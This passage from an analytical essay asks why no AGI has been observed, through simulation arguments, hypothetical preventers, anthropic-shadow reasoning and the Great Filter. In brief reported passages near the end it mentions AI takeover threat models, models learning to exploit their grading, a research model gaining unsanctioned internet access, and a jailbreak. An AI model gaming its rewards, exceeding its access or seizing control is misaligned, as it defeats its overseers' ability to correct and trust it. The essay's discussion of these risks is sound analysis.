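$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,N}{f_P\,f_I\,N+1}$$

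Here f<sub>P</sub> is the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, f<sub>I</sub> is the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and N is the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. Suppose one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, one in 100 of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. The product is 100, so 100/101 or about 99% of people like us live in simulations. If we have no evidence about which group we belong to, we should be about 99% sure that we live in one too. Because N could be enormous, we can avoid this conclusion only if f<sub>P</sub> or f<sub>I</sub> is tiny, and these two possibilities are the first two claims.

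Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three is true. He gives the third a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number.

N could be enormous because simulating people may take relatively little computing power. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and that simulating the mental history of everyone who has ever lived would take 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. (His inputs, 100 billion people who live for 50 years each, give about ten times as many.) He thought a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. Even at the high end of the corrected range, it could simulate all of that mental history in about 15 millionths of a second.

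### What an AGI would cost the operators

Would operators with such computers mind if we built an AGI? We can compare what they already spend on people with what AI would add. With 8 billion people and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for each brain, people cost

$$8\times10^{9}\times10^{16}=8\times10^{25}\ \text{operations per second}$$

An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could do about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is 5,000 times less. (The way Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips, by their speed on less precise 8-bit numbers, would reduce this to about 2,500.)

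| What the operators would have to compute | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One AGI as demanding as a brain | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| All AI chips operating at the end of 2025 | 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| One year's growth in world population, about 70 million people | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 8 billion brains | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| One planet-sized computer | 10<sup>42</sup> |

An AGI as demanding as a brain would require about as much computation from the operators as a baby. They already allow population growth that adds over 40 times as much computation each year as all the AI chips of 2025 combined. Saving computation is therefore a weak motive for preventing the first AGI.

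Saving computation would also be a strange reason to single out AGI. A chip does about the same number of operations whether it runs an AGI or an ordinary chatbot, so operators who wanted to save computation would limit the number of chips, which they haven't done. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, AI computing capacity would overtake that of the 8 billion human brains in early 2033, or in 2029 if Byrnes is right that a brain needs only 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

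The better version of the argument is about what an AGI might do next. If it led to a superintelligence that built a planet-sized computer, the load would be about 10<sup>16</sup> times that of all human brains. The operators couldn't easily fake such a machine. Bostrom expects them to save effort by filling in microscopic details only when somebody looks. But his 2003 paper made an exception for devices, such as computers, that we design to use unobserved microscopic events to get results we can check.

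Bostrom says that simulators could stop a civilisation from using excessive computing power, or end it soon after it starts to. This partly supports Cogliati's suggestion. However, it gives the simulators a reason to act only when the civilisation's computing use becomes large, which might be years after the first AGI, and they would only need to limit its computers.

The operators of a simulation might even be running it to see AGI arrive, in which case they would have no reason to prevent it. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue that simulations of the origin of the first AGI should be among the most common kinds, and that most simulations end after they have modelled it. They also suggest that the operators could be aliens rather than our descendants, simulating civilisations like ours to learn how common other civilisations are and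 so solve their own Fermi paradox.

### Could anyone run the simulation?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza thinks it is physically impossible for a universe like ours to simulate ours. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the fact that computation takes energy. Physics limits how much information fits into a region of space, how little energy it takes to erase one bit, and how fast anything can process the information. He applies these limits to three simulations:

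- To simulate the visible universe down to the smallest meaningful length would take more energy than the visible universe contains.
- To simulate only the Earth in the same detail would take as much energy as converting a whole cluster of stars, and roughly as much again for every step forward in time.
- A coarser Earth would need only enough detail to reproduce the most energetic neutrinos (particles that pass straight through the planet) that detectors have recorded. Setting it up would take no more energy than the Sun gives off in two minutes. But even if the computer were a black hole, the fastest kind that physics allows, one simulated second would take geological ages.

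Vazza accepts that a universe with very different physical constants might be able to simulate ours, and says that science can't test the idea of a universe with entirely different laws.

Bostrom replies that this misses the point, because a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown made the same objection in the journal that published Vazza's paper, and explain it in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They argue that what matters is the resources needed to simulate experience, which nobody has shown to be large. Vazza had anticipated this objection, arguing that people who share a world, do experiments and compare their results need a consistent model of that world, and that this quickly becomes as demanding as his coarse Earth. Edge and Brown call that an assertion. Vazza (2026) joked online that the two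 sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and said he stood by his result.

Bostrom, Edge and Brown seem to have the stronger argument. Vazza himself grants in a footnote that a skilled simulator could give astronomers fake data using modest extra resources. It isn't clear why the simulator couldn't also fake a neutrino detector's readings, without tracking every neutrino through the Earth.

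Neither side's account of the simulation supports the idea that its operators prevent AGI to save money. If the simulation computes all the physics, a kilogram of silicon takes the same amount of computation whether it is in an AGI's processor or in sand on a beach. If it computes only what people experience, people account for most of the computation, at least for the next few years.

### What prevention should look like

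If something outside were preventing AGI, we would expect laboratories to see unexplained failures or hit the same ceiling whatever method they used. Neither has happened. The closest thing to a ceiling was the stall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which ended in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He runs Anthropic and was arguing for a slowdown, so he had some reason to stress the speed, but METR's measurements also show an acceleration.

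The preventer may intervene only at the last step. This would make sense for a guardian who, like a park ranger, tolerates small disturbances, or for operators who object only to planet-sized computers. It makes little sense for an AGI that wants no rivals, because waiting lets them grow stronger.

The last-step version fits the record only by specifying where the preventer stops AI, which makes it less probable at the outset. Suppose that a preventer was equally likely to stop AI at any of ten levels, from the first programs that learned from data to AGI. AI has now passed nine of them, so the only version left is the one that stops it at AGI, which had a tenth of the hypothesis's original probability. On Davidson's numbers, the silence favors a perfect preventer over the ordinary explanation by a factor of 1.2 to 4. Multiplying by a tenth gives 0.12 to 0.4. If the ordinary explanation made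 the progress unsurprising, the record as a whole counts against a preventer by a factor of 2.5 to about 8. The ten levels are invented, but with any reasonable number of them the progress outweighs the silence.

This version can be tested. If it is right, laboratories that get close to AGI should all begin to fail at about the same level, for reasons they can't find. If somebody builds a system that everyone accepts as AGI, no effective preventer exists. Lifland and colleagues forecast that such a system could be built before 2028.

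### When people do the preventing

People also hold AI back, and doing so leaves a lot of evidence. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 under published rules. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world lacks such tools today.

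Some proposals go much further. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested restricting chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, as well as any hardware capable of 15,840 teraFLOP/s or more. Byrnes thinks an AGI could run on a gaming card with about 1/200 of that speed. If he is right, the speed limit alone wouldn't prevent AGI. Cogliati thinks the limits are probably meant to prevent superintelligence. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* argues that if ordinary computers are enough to run AGI, governments would also have to restrict research, which is harder than restricting hardware.

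Cogliati's "fatal gap" is an objection to hardware limits in general. He supposes that an ethical AGI, one that can avoid harming others, needs more computing power than an unethical one, because removing the part that works out which atoms other beings are using, and letting the AGI take any atoms it can, would make it smaller. If a limit falls between the two requirements, people can build only an unethical AGI, so a stricter limit might be more dangerous than a looser one.

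Commenters replied that an AGI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost certainly be unethical anyway. Cogliati answered with an example in which people have a 10% chance of surviving a randomly created superintelligence. Even then, the stricter limit is usually safer. If the looser limit leaves an 80% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the stricter limit makes disaster certain whenever somebody succeeds, but cuts the chance of success to 50%, the chance of disaster is 50%. With a 10% chance of survival under the looser limit, the stricter limit is more dangerous only if it reduces the chance of success by less than a tenth.

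Companies have also stopped their own work. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*

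Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even a delay at one company that outsiders can't audit was reported in a prospectus, an essay by the chief executive and the newspapers. An alien or a hidden AGI would have to hold back the whole industry without leaving any such record.

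These human efforts are too recent to explain why there was no AGI in 2024, and they have had little effect since. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the postponement, and thezvi notes that the company is still racing towards superintelligence (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

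Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and the Chinese government did not.

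## It kills everyone who would have seen it

Perhaps nothing prevents AGI, and people often build it in other worlds but never live to talk about it. This explanation has three premises:

1. AGI almost always kills every observer in the world where it appears.
2. It does so before they can register that it exists.
3. There are many worlds like ours, which could be distant planets or branches of quantum reality.

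If all three are true, observers find themselves only in worlds where AGI failed or never came, so they see no AGI however common it is elsewhere. Cogliati seems to have had both kinds of world in mind when he wrote, in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, that we are only having this discussion "on planets or quantum branches where we are not dead".

The third premise matters because, if there were only one world, our survival despite a deadly AGI would be unexplained luck. With enough worlds, somebody is bound to survive by chance, and only survivors can wonder why they have seen no AGI.

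The first two premises go well beyond the claim that AGI is dangerous. To explain why nobody has observed AGI, they need it to kill everyone, nearly every time, without warning. Cogliati himself distinguishes deadly, restrictive and good outcomes, and thinks AGI will probably be either deadly or restrictive. A restrictive AGI might get rid of all powerful computers to prevent anyone from building a hostile rival, but leave people alive. Those people would know about AGI, as would anyone who lived alongside one for a few months before it killed them, or who survived a failed attempt at extermination.

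### The anthropic shadow

Observation selection effects are real, and they are a reason for caution about what evolution's success shows. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the example that every human has an unbroken chain of ancestors going back to the first microbes, although any particular lineage has only a tiny chance of lasting that long.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies the idea to disasters. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence. For example, nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it. The paper concludes that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate such risks.

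Suppose a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Survivors can have two kinds of history. Either the catastrophe didn't happen, which has a probability of 1 − P, or it happened and they survived it, which has a probability of PQ. The probability that it happened, given that they survived, is therefore

$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{survival})=\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

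With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so the catastrophe strikes half of all worlds but is in the past of only one surviving world in 11. Ćirković and colleagues say that the actual probability is then 5.5 times our initial estimate. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and for events that nobody survives they write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They list AI among the risks to humanity's existence but mostly discuss natural disasters.

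Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument about cosmic disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argue that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't rule out even a rate of one such disaster every 10,000 years in a typical region, because only regions that happened to escape would have anyone in them.

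They tried to get around the problem using the Earth's age. If these disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. But the Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

A reply from the same month, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that if disasters hit planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate. The objection works for disasters that strike existing planets, but vacuum decay would also stop new planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom add that their limit doesn't generally apply to man-made disasters, so it offers no reassurance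 about AGI.

### Jack, Jill and the dog that didn't bark

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. In his Supervolcano case, the Earth has one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack is the nth Earthling. He knows Q but not P, and he learns from the geological record that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far. Life survived all of them. Thomas thinks that if n is large enough, Jack should be confident that P is close to f.

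His argument starts with an uncontroversial case. Jacob tosses an ordinary coin n times, gets heads a fraction f of the time, and concludes that the chance of heads is about f.

In the Barking Dog case, Jacob's dog Gemma gets excited by portraits. Each time the coin lands heads, she barks with probability 1 − Q, but today she never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias, because the chance that she stays quiet through k heads is Q<sup>k</sup> whatever the bias is.

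The next case involves Martians, who face no risk of extinction. Jill is the nth Martian, and she learns everything Jack knows about the Earth. For her, an eruption on Earth is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, so she should conclude that P is about f. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, because it wouldn't have prevented her existence.

Jack and Jill can share all their knowledge of both planets, including the fact that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. The only relevant difference is then that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Whatever the value of P, someone with only their shared evidence could be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas considers the two equally likely. Jack therefore learns nothing about P from finding out that he is Jack, and he should agree with Jill even though he couldn't have seen the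 alternative.

Thomas explains the mistake in three steps:

- (A) Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- (B) If we take survival for granted, the historical frequency is evidence for a true rate that is higher than the observed one.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose that life survives one eruption in ten, and that Jack is the 11th Earthling and finds a single eruption in the past. He compares two possible values of P:

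| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 | Which value it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Life survives 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by a factor of 281 |
| (B) Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| (C) Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

Getting heads once in 11 coin tosses would also favor a probability of heads of 1/11 over 1/2 by a factor of 72. Thomas reads the older papers as concentrating on (B) and neglecting (A).

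An AGI that always kills everyone corresponds to Q = 0. If every eruption is fatal, Jack knows without looking at any rocks that there have been none. Ćirković and his co-authors would give the absence of past eruptions no weight. Thomas compares it to a coin landing tails 1,000 times in a row, after which anyone should be confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The true chance is probably a little above the observed frequency of zero, but only because a chance can't be negative.

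The shadow seems convincing because it resembles cases where selection does make evidence worthless. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish, she learns nothing about small ones. But suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she couldn't have caught one. The existence of an nth Earthling is similar evidence for Jack, because an nth Earthling is much more likely to exist if eruptions are rare.

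### Who else you might have been

Part of this dispute depends on whether you accept the Self-Sampling Assumption or the Self-Indication Assumption, two rival ways of reasoning from your own existence. The Doomsday Argument shows how they differ. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, with equal probability, and that you are the 45,639,104th to be born.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you are a random pick from the people who actually exist. Your chance of getting your number is one in a billion if there are a billion people and one in a trillion if there are a trillion, so the odds are 1,000 to one that humanity will end early.

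Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you start with odds of 1,000 to one in favor of the larger population, because it has 1,000 times as many people. These odds exactly cancel the ones from your birth number. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) likewise finds that the argument fails if you treat yourself as a random pick from all possible observers.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* finds no anthropic shadow under either of these assumptions. People who believe in the shadow say that we learn nothing from having survived, because we would find ourselves alive whether the risk had been high or low. The essay's example is a Cold War that had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, with the two possibilities equally likely beforehand. Survival had a 1% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, so both assumptions give odds of 90 to one on the lower risk, which leaves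 the higher one with a probability of 1.1%. The assumptions agree because, in this example, all the histories in which we survive have the same number of people.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the argument for the shadow needs two further assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that somebody is sure to survive. The second is that your reference class, the group you treat yourself as a random member of, contains only observers at the same point in history as you. Everyone in that class has survived to that point, however dangerous the world is, so your survival is not evidence of safety.

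Such a narrow class is hard to justify, or even to define. For aliens, the "same point" might mean 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after their ancestors began to speak. If the class also includes people who lived earlier, you could have been one of them, and reaching the present is evidence of safety again. A wide class also brings back the Doomsday Argument, but that argument makes every threat to humanity look worse, not just AGI. Bostrom rejects the Doomsday Argument because it depends so heavily on the choice of class, and the essay proposes treating the shadow the same way.

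Thomas also makes the contestable assumption that we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, such as coin tosses. Somebody could instead match them while pretending not to know who they are. When they then learned who they were, they would shift towards outcomes with fewer people, as in the Doomsday Argument. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins depended on how many people a toss eventually brings into existence. That seems right, but he expects it to remain controversial.

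### Defending the shadow

Jonas Moss gave the most interesting defence in the comments on *Against Anthropic Shadow*. The essay compared extinction with a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People who see a blue sky can ignore its colour when they estimate the risk, for the same reason that Jacob can ignore his dog. Moss replied that the comparison leaves out selection. If somebody outside the universe generated worlds, threw away every one with a green sky, and showed you the first blue one, you should correct for the worlds you were never going to see. He thought we are in the same position with worlds where we are dead.

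The essay answers that the outsider in this story keeps going until there is a world to show you, whereas nobody guaranteed that we would exist to see ours, especially if ours is the only world.

The author also offered a test. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You play Russian roulette with the gun you chose and survive. You then have to play again, and you may switch guns. If you learned nothing from surviving, you should be indifferent between keeping your gun and switching. But a player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 0.1% chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once.

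Moss came to agree that it is incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about the guns and as uncertain when choosing between them. He withdrew his original argument but remained uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the anthropic shadow. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding, and sterilising the planet, every 100 million years. The chance of no explosion in 4.5 billion years would then be one in 2<sup>45</sup>, or about one in 35 trillion. He accepts that under the Self-Indication Assumption we should expect to live in a universe where such explosions are rarer, because that universe would have more inhabited planets. But he thinks some dangers may be common to all habitable planets, in which case there would be no safer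 universe for us to expect to live in.

This allows for a hidden danger but gives no evidence that one exists. Turchin is mainly concerned that if a disaster is long overdue, a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. That is a reason to be careful with new technology even after many uneventful years, but it does little to explain why those years were uneventful.

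### Ten years without a fatal AGI

Suppose a fatal AGI had a 10% chance of appearing in each of the last ten years. Our chance of surviving all ten was 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, whereas without the danger it would have been 1. Someone who initially gave the danger a 50% probability should now give it 0.35/1.35, or 26%. On the strongest selection view, anyone around to think about the question is certain to have survived, so the probability of survival counts as 1 with or without the danger, and the estimate stays at 50%.

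| Yearly chance of a fatal AGI | Chance of surviving ten years | Belief in the danger afterwards, starting from 50% | Belief on the strongest selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

Survival may therefore be no evidence against a deadly AGI, but it is never evidence that such an AGI exists, because people are no more likely to survive with one than without one.

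Not seeing AGI is slightly different evidence from surviving, because we could have survived and seen a harmless AGI. On the strongest selection view, a perfectly deadly AGI guarantees that observers see no AGI, just as a flawless preventer does. The silence therefore favors the deadly-AGI explanation over the ordinary one by the same small factor, about 1.2 on Davidson's central numbers. If Thomas is right, the silence favors the ordinary explanation instead. The deadly-AGI explanation is only interesting if AGI was likely to have appeared by now, and the more likely a deadly AGI was to have appeared, the less likely we were to be here.

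Someone who believes AGI is deadly could avoid this penalty by adding that it is very hard to build. Our survival would then be unsurprising, but the difficulty alone would explain why no one has observed AGI.

### Surviving in a quantum branch

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Cogliati's quantum version of the argument therefore doesn't need other planets. If AGI kills everyone in most branches, we are in one of the others.

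The comments on *Anthropically Blind*, an essay against the anthropic shadow, include a test of this reasoning. Somebody sits in a sealed box for an hour with a radioactive atom whose half-life is one minute. If the atom decays, the box fills with poison. The atom has a one in 2<sup>60</sup> chance of lasting the hour, or about one in 10<sup>18</sup>, but in some branch the person walks out unharmed. People who believe in "quantum immortality" say the person should expect to experience surviving.

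The essay rejects this reasoning because branches don't all count equally. The Born rule, a basic part of quantum mechanics, gives each branch a weight equal to the ordinary probability of its outcome. The branch where the atom doesn't decay has the same tiny weight whether decay would release poison or do nothing. Physicists who saw the person walk out should suspect that the box was faulty or that their theory was wrong. Once outside, the person would have the same evidence as the physicists and no good reason to disagree with them.

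The same goes for AGI. If a theory gave us only a one in a million chance of being alive today, our being alive would be a good reason to doubt it, even if every branch is real.

Quantum branches may also be less varied than the argument requires. Branches that separated from ours last year presumably have nearly the same computers, researchers and published papers. If everyone here lacks an idea needed for AGI, people in nearly all of those branches probably lack it too. Older branches could differ much more, but it isn't clear why most of them would have found AGI before us.

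### The collider that kept failing

There is one observation that might support deadly AGI on the strongest selection view, which is a long series of unlikely failures. The precedent is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had feared that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or set off vacuum decay. In September 2008, nine days after its first beams circulated, an accident damaged the machine and put it out of action for more than a year. Yudkowsky responded with a blog post called *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*

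If a working collider destroys the world, survivors will only see colliders that failed. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes a strange use for such a machine, called probability pumping. You set the collider to switch on whenever some other catastrophe happens. The only surviving worlds are then those where the catastrophe didn't happen or the collider failed.

Suppose each attempt to start the collider has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of five failures in a row is one in 100,000, whether or not a working collider would be deadly, so on Thomas's view they aren't evidence of danger. On the strongest selection view, the five failures are certain if the collider is deadly, so they would favor that hypothesis by a factor of 100,000.

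*Anthropically Blind* argues that a series of collider failures would be better evidence of an "anthropic angel", meaning anything that protects us from disaster, than of a deadly collider. The angel could be Superman sabotaging the collider. One commenter suggested a more ordinary cause, a cleaning company that keeps breaking things. Either would make further failures likely, whereas a deadly collider would not cause them.

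The collider eventually worked without killing everyone. It restarted in November 2009, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

AI research has not had even the initial run of bad luck. If AGI had been close to killing everyone for years, survivors might expect to remember promising training runs that crashed for no reason, or data centres that burned down the night before a launch. Instead, AI has advanced in four years from GPT-3.5 to Claude, which worked with a mathematician on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

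The interruptions of 2026 had ordinary causes. thezvi's *AI #173* describes how the White House shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by imposing export controls late one Friday afternoon. The administration said it was responding to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to it. Anthropic had newer versions of both models ready by September. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay were also company decisions, which both companies explained publicly.

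Survivors wouldn't necessarily see dramatic accidents, though. *Anthropically Blind* points out that more observers survive in ways that require fewer things to go right. Most survivors should therefore live in worlds that avoided deadly AGI in some unremarkable way, for example because AI research stalled decades ago.

Our rapid progress toward AGI is rather odd if AGI kills everyone who would have seen it. Suppose that AI stalls early in half of all worlds and comes close to AGI in the other half. If AGI is harmless, half of all observers' worlds are close to it. If AGI kills everyone in 99% of the worlds that come close, only about 1% of the surviving worlds (0.005/0.505) are close to it. On these invented numbers, the progress we see is about 50 times less likely if AGI is deadly, even after allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it.

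It could easily be true that only systems well beyond today's are deadly, so the killing hasn't started in worlds at our stage. In that case, selection hasn't removed any worlds like ours, and we have seen no AGI because nobody has built one yet.

### How deadly AGI would have to be

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reports another objection, from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. So if nuclear wars were common, most people would live after one and should find evidence of past mass deaths. The same should be true of AGI, unless it almost always kills everyone.

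The formula from Ćirković and colleagues shows how strict this condition is. Let P be the chance that AGI has appeared in a world by now, and Q the chance that people there survive it. Take P to be 90%, as somebody might if they found the silence very puzzling. The share of surviving worlds where people have seen AGI is then:

| Chance that an AGI kills everyone | Surviving worlds that have seen AGI |
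|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% |

Even if AGI killed everyone nine times out of ten, people in nearly half of the surviving worlds would have seen one. Survivors should expect not to have seen an AGI only if it kills everyone around 99% of the time or more.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to claiming this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, and so can't choose what goals it ends up with. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have uses for the resources people need to live, and people couldn't stop it. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

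Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of helpfulness, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

A takeover doesn't have to kill everyone, however. In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. His recent remarks sound more pessimistic, but his estimate would have to rise much further to reach 99%, and a takeover that killed most people would still leave witnesses.

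Other researchers give lower estimates. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers can inspect and adjust everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. The incidents of 2026 suggest that control is harder than the title implies. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

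These figures don't quite match the quantity in the formula, because some include the possibility that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, and the survey counts disempowerment along with death. The chance of a takeover once a superintelligence exists could be well above the overall estimate, but the chance that it kills everyone must be lower than the chance that it takes over.

Superintelligence is also not the same as AGI. Unless an AGI became superintelligent almost at once, people would have time to notice it and argue about whether it counted as AGI, as they have with Astra. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that AGI has already killed everyone in most worlds. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement, which would be pointless if nobody could foresee it.

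## Why no AGI from another civilisation has been seen

The commenter who replied to Cogliati also asked why no AGI built by another civilisation has spread to Earth. This question is much closer to Fermi's, because although lack of time is a good explanation for why no AGI has been built on Earth, it is a poor one for why none has come from elsewhere in the Galaxy.

A commenter on *AGI Fermi Paradox* suggested three kinds of answer. Civilisations may be so rare that no AGI has reached us yet. An alien AGI may already be here but hidden. Or the question may rest on a mistake, for instance because we live in a simulation that contains no other civilisations. The commenter thought it very unlikely that AGI is too hard for anyone to make, given how easily people had built systems that seem nearly human-level. The results of 2026 make this explanation look even less likely.

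### The Great Filter

The Great Filter is the usual name, coined by the economist Robin Hanson, for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps along the way: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonies. At least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks.

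Hanson expects the ninth step, space colonisation, to be visible. Only a few members of a civilisation have to want to leave for it to begin, and even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers. Colonists would probably rebuild what they found, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by ordinary physical processes that don't involve life.

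Hanson counts about a billion trillion stars (10<sup>21</sup>) in the part of the universe whose past we can see, and no sign of a civilisation expanding from any of them. If one star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, then 10<sup>15</sup> civilisations have had a chance to expand visibly and none has, which would be terrible news for us. If we are the only civilisation so far, the lack of visible expansion doesn't have that implication. Bostrom's *Where are they* (2008) states that the filter is either behind us or ahead of us. Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get as far as we have, the harder the remaining steps must be.

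### Garrett's proposal

AI is one candidate for a filter ahead of us. Bailey raised the possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), and the astronomer Michael Garrett worked out a quantitative version in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). Garrett assumes that every technical civilisation develops AI and then superintelligence. He expects this to happen before any of them has a lasting settlement on a second planet, because software improves much faster than spaceflight.

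AI could bring disaster to a civilisation in two ways. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might consider its makers a nuisance and release a deadly virus. A civilisation could survive the loss of a planet and learn from it only if it had already settled others. Garrett concludes that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

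He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1. For the next three, which cover life, intelligence and technology, he adopts an optimistic 0.1 in total. The number of civilisations we could detect in the Galaxy is then

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

or one or two at any time. Radio telescopes that look at small patches of sky would almost certainly miss them.

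This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of radio signals, but Garrett has a much bigger problem in explaining what happened to the AIs. If N is 0.01 times L, the same numbers imply that a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every hundred years. That makes 10 million in the last billion years, and on his assumptions nearly all of them built powerful AI.

### The AI should be visible too

An AI that destroys its makers might spread through space in their place. Hanson remarked in passing that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, because we should be able to see it. Gregory Lewis developed this remark into an essay, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter* (2015). He argued that if civilisations like ours were common and usually fell to such AIs, we should see the AIs spreading across the universe, or they should have wiped us out already.

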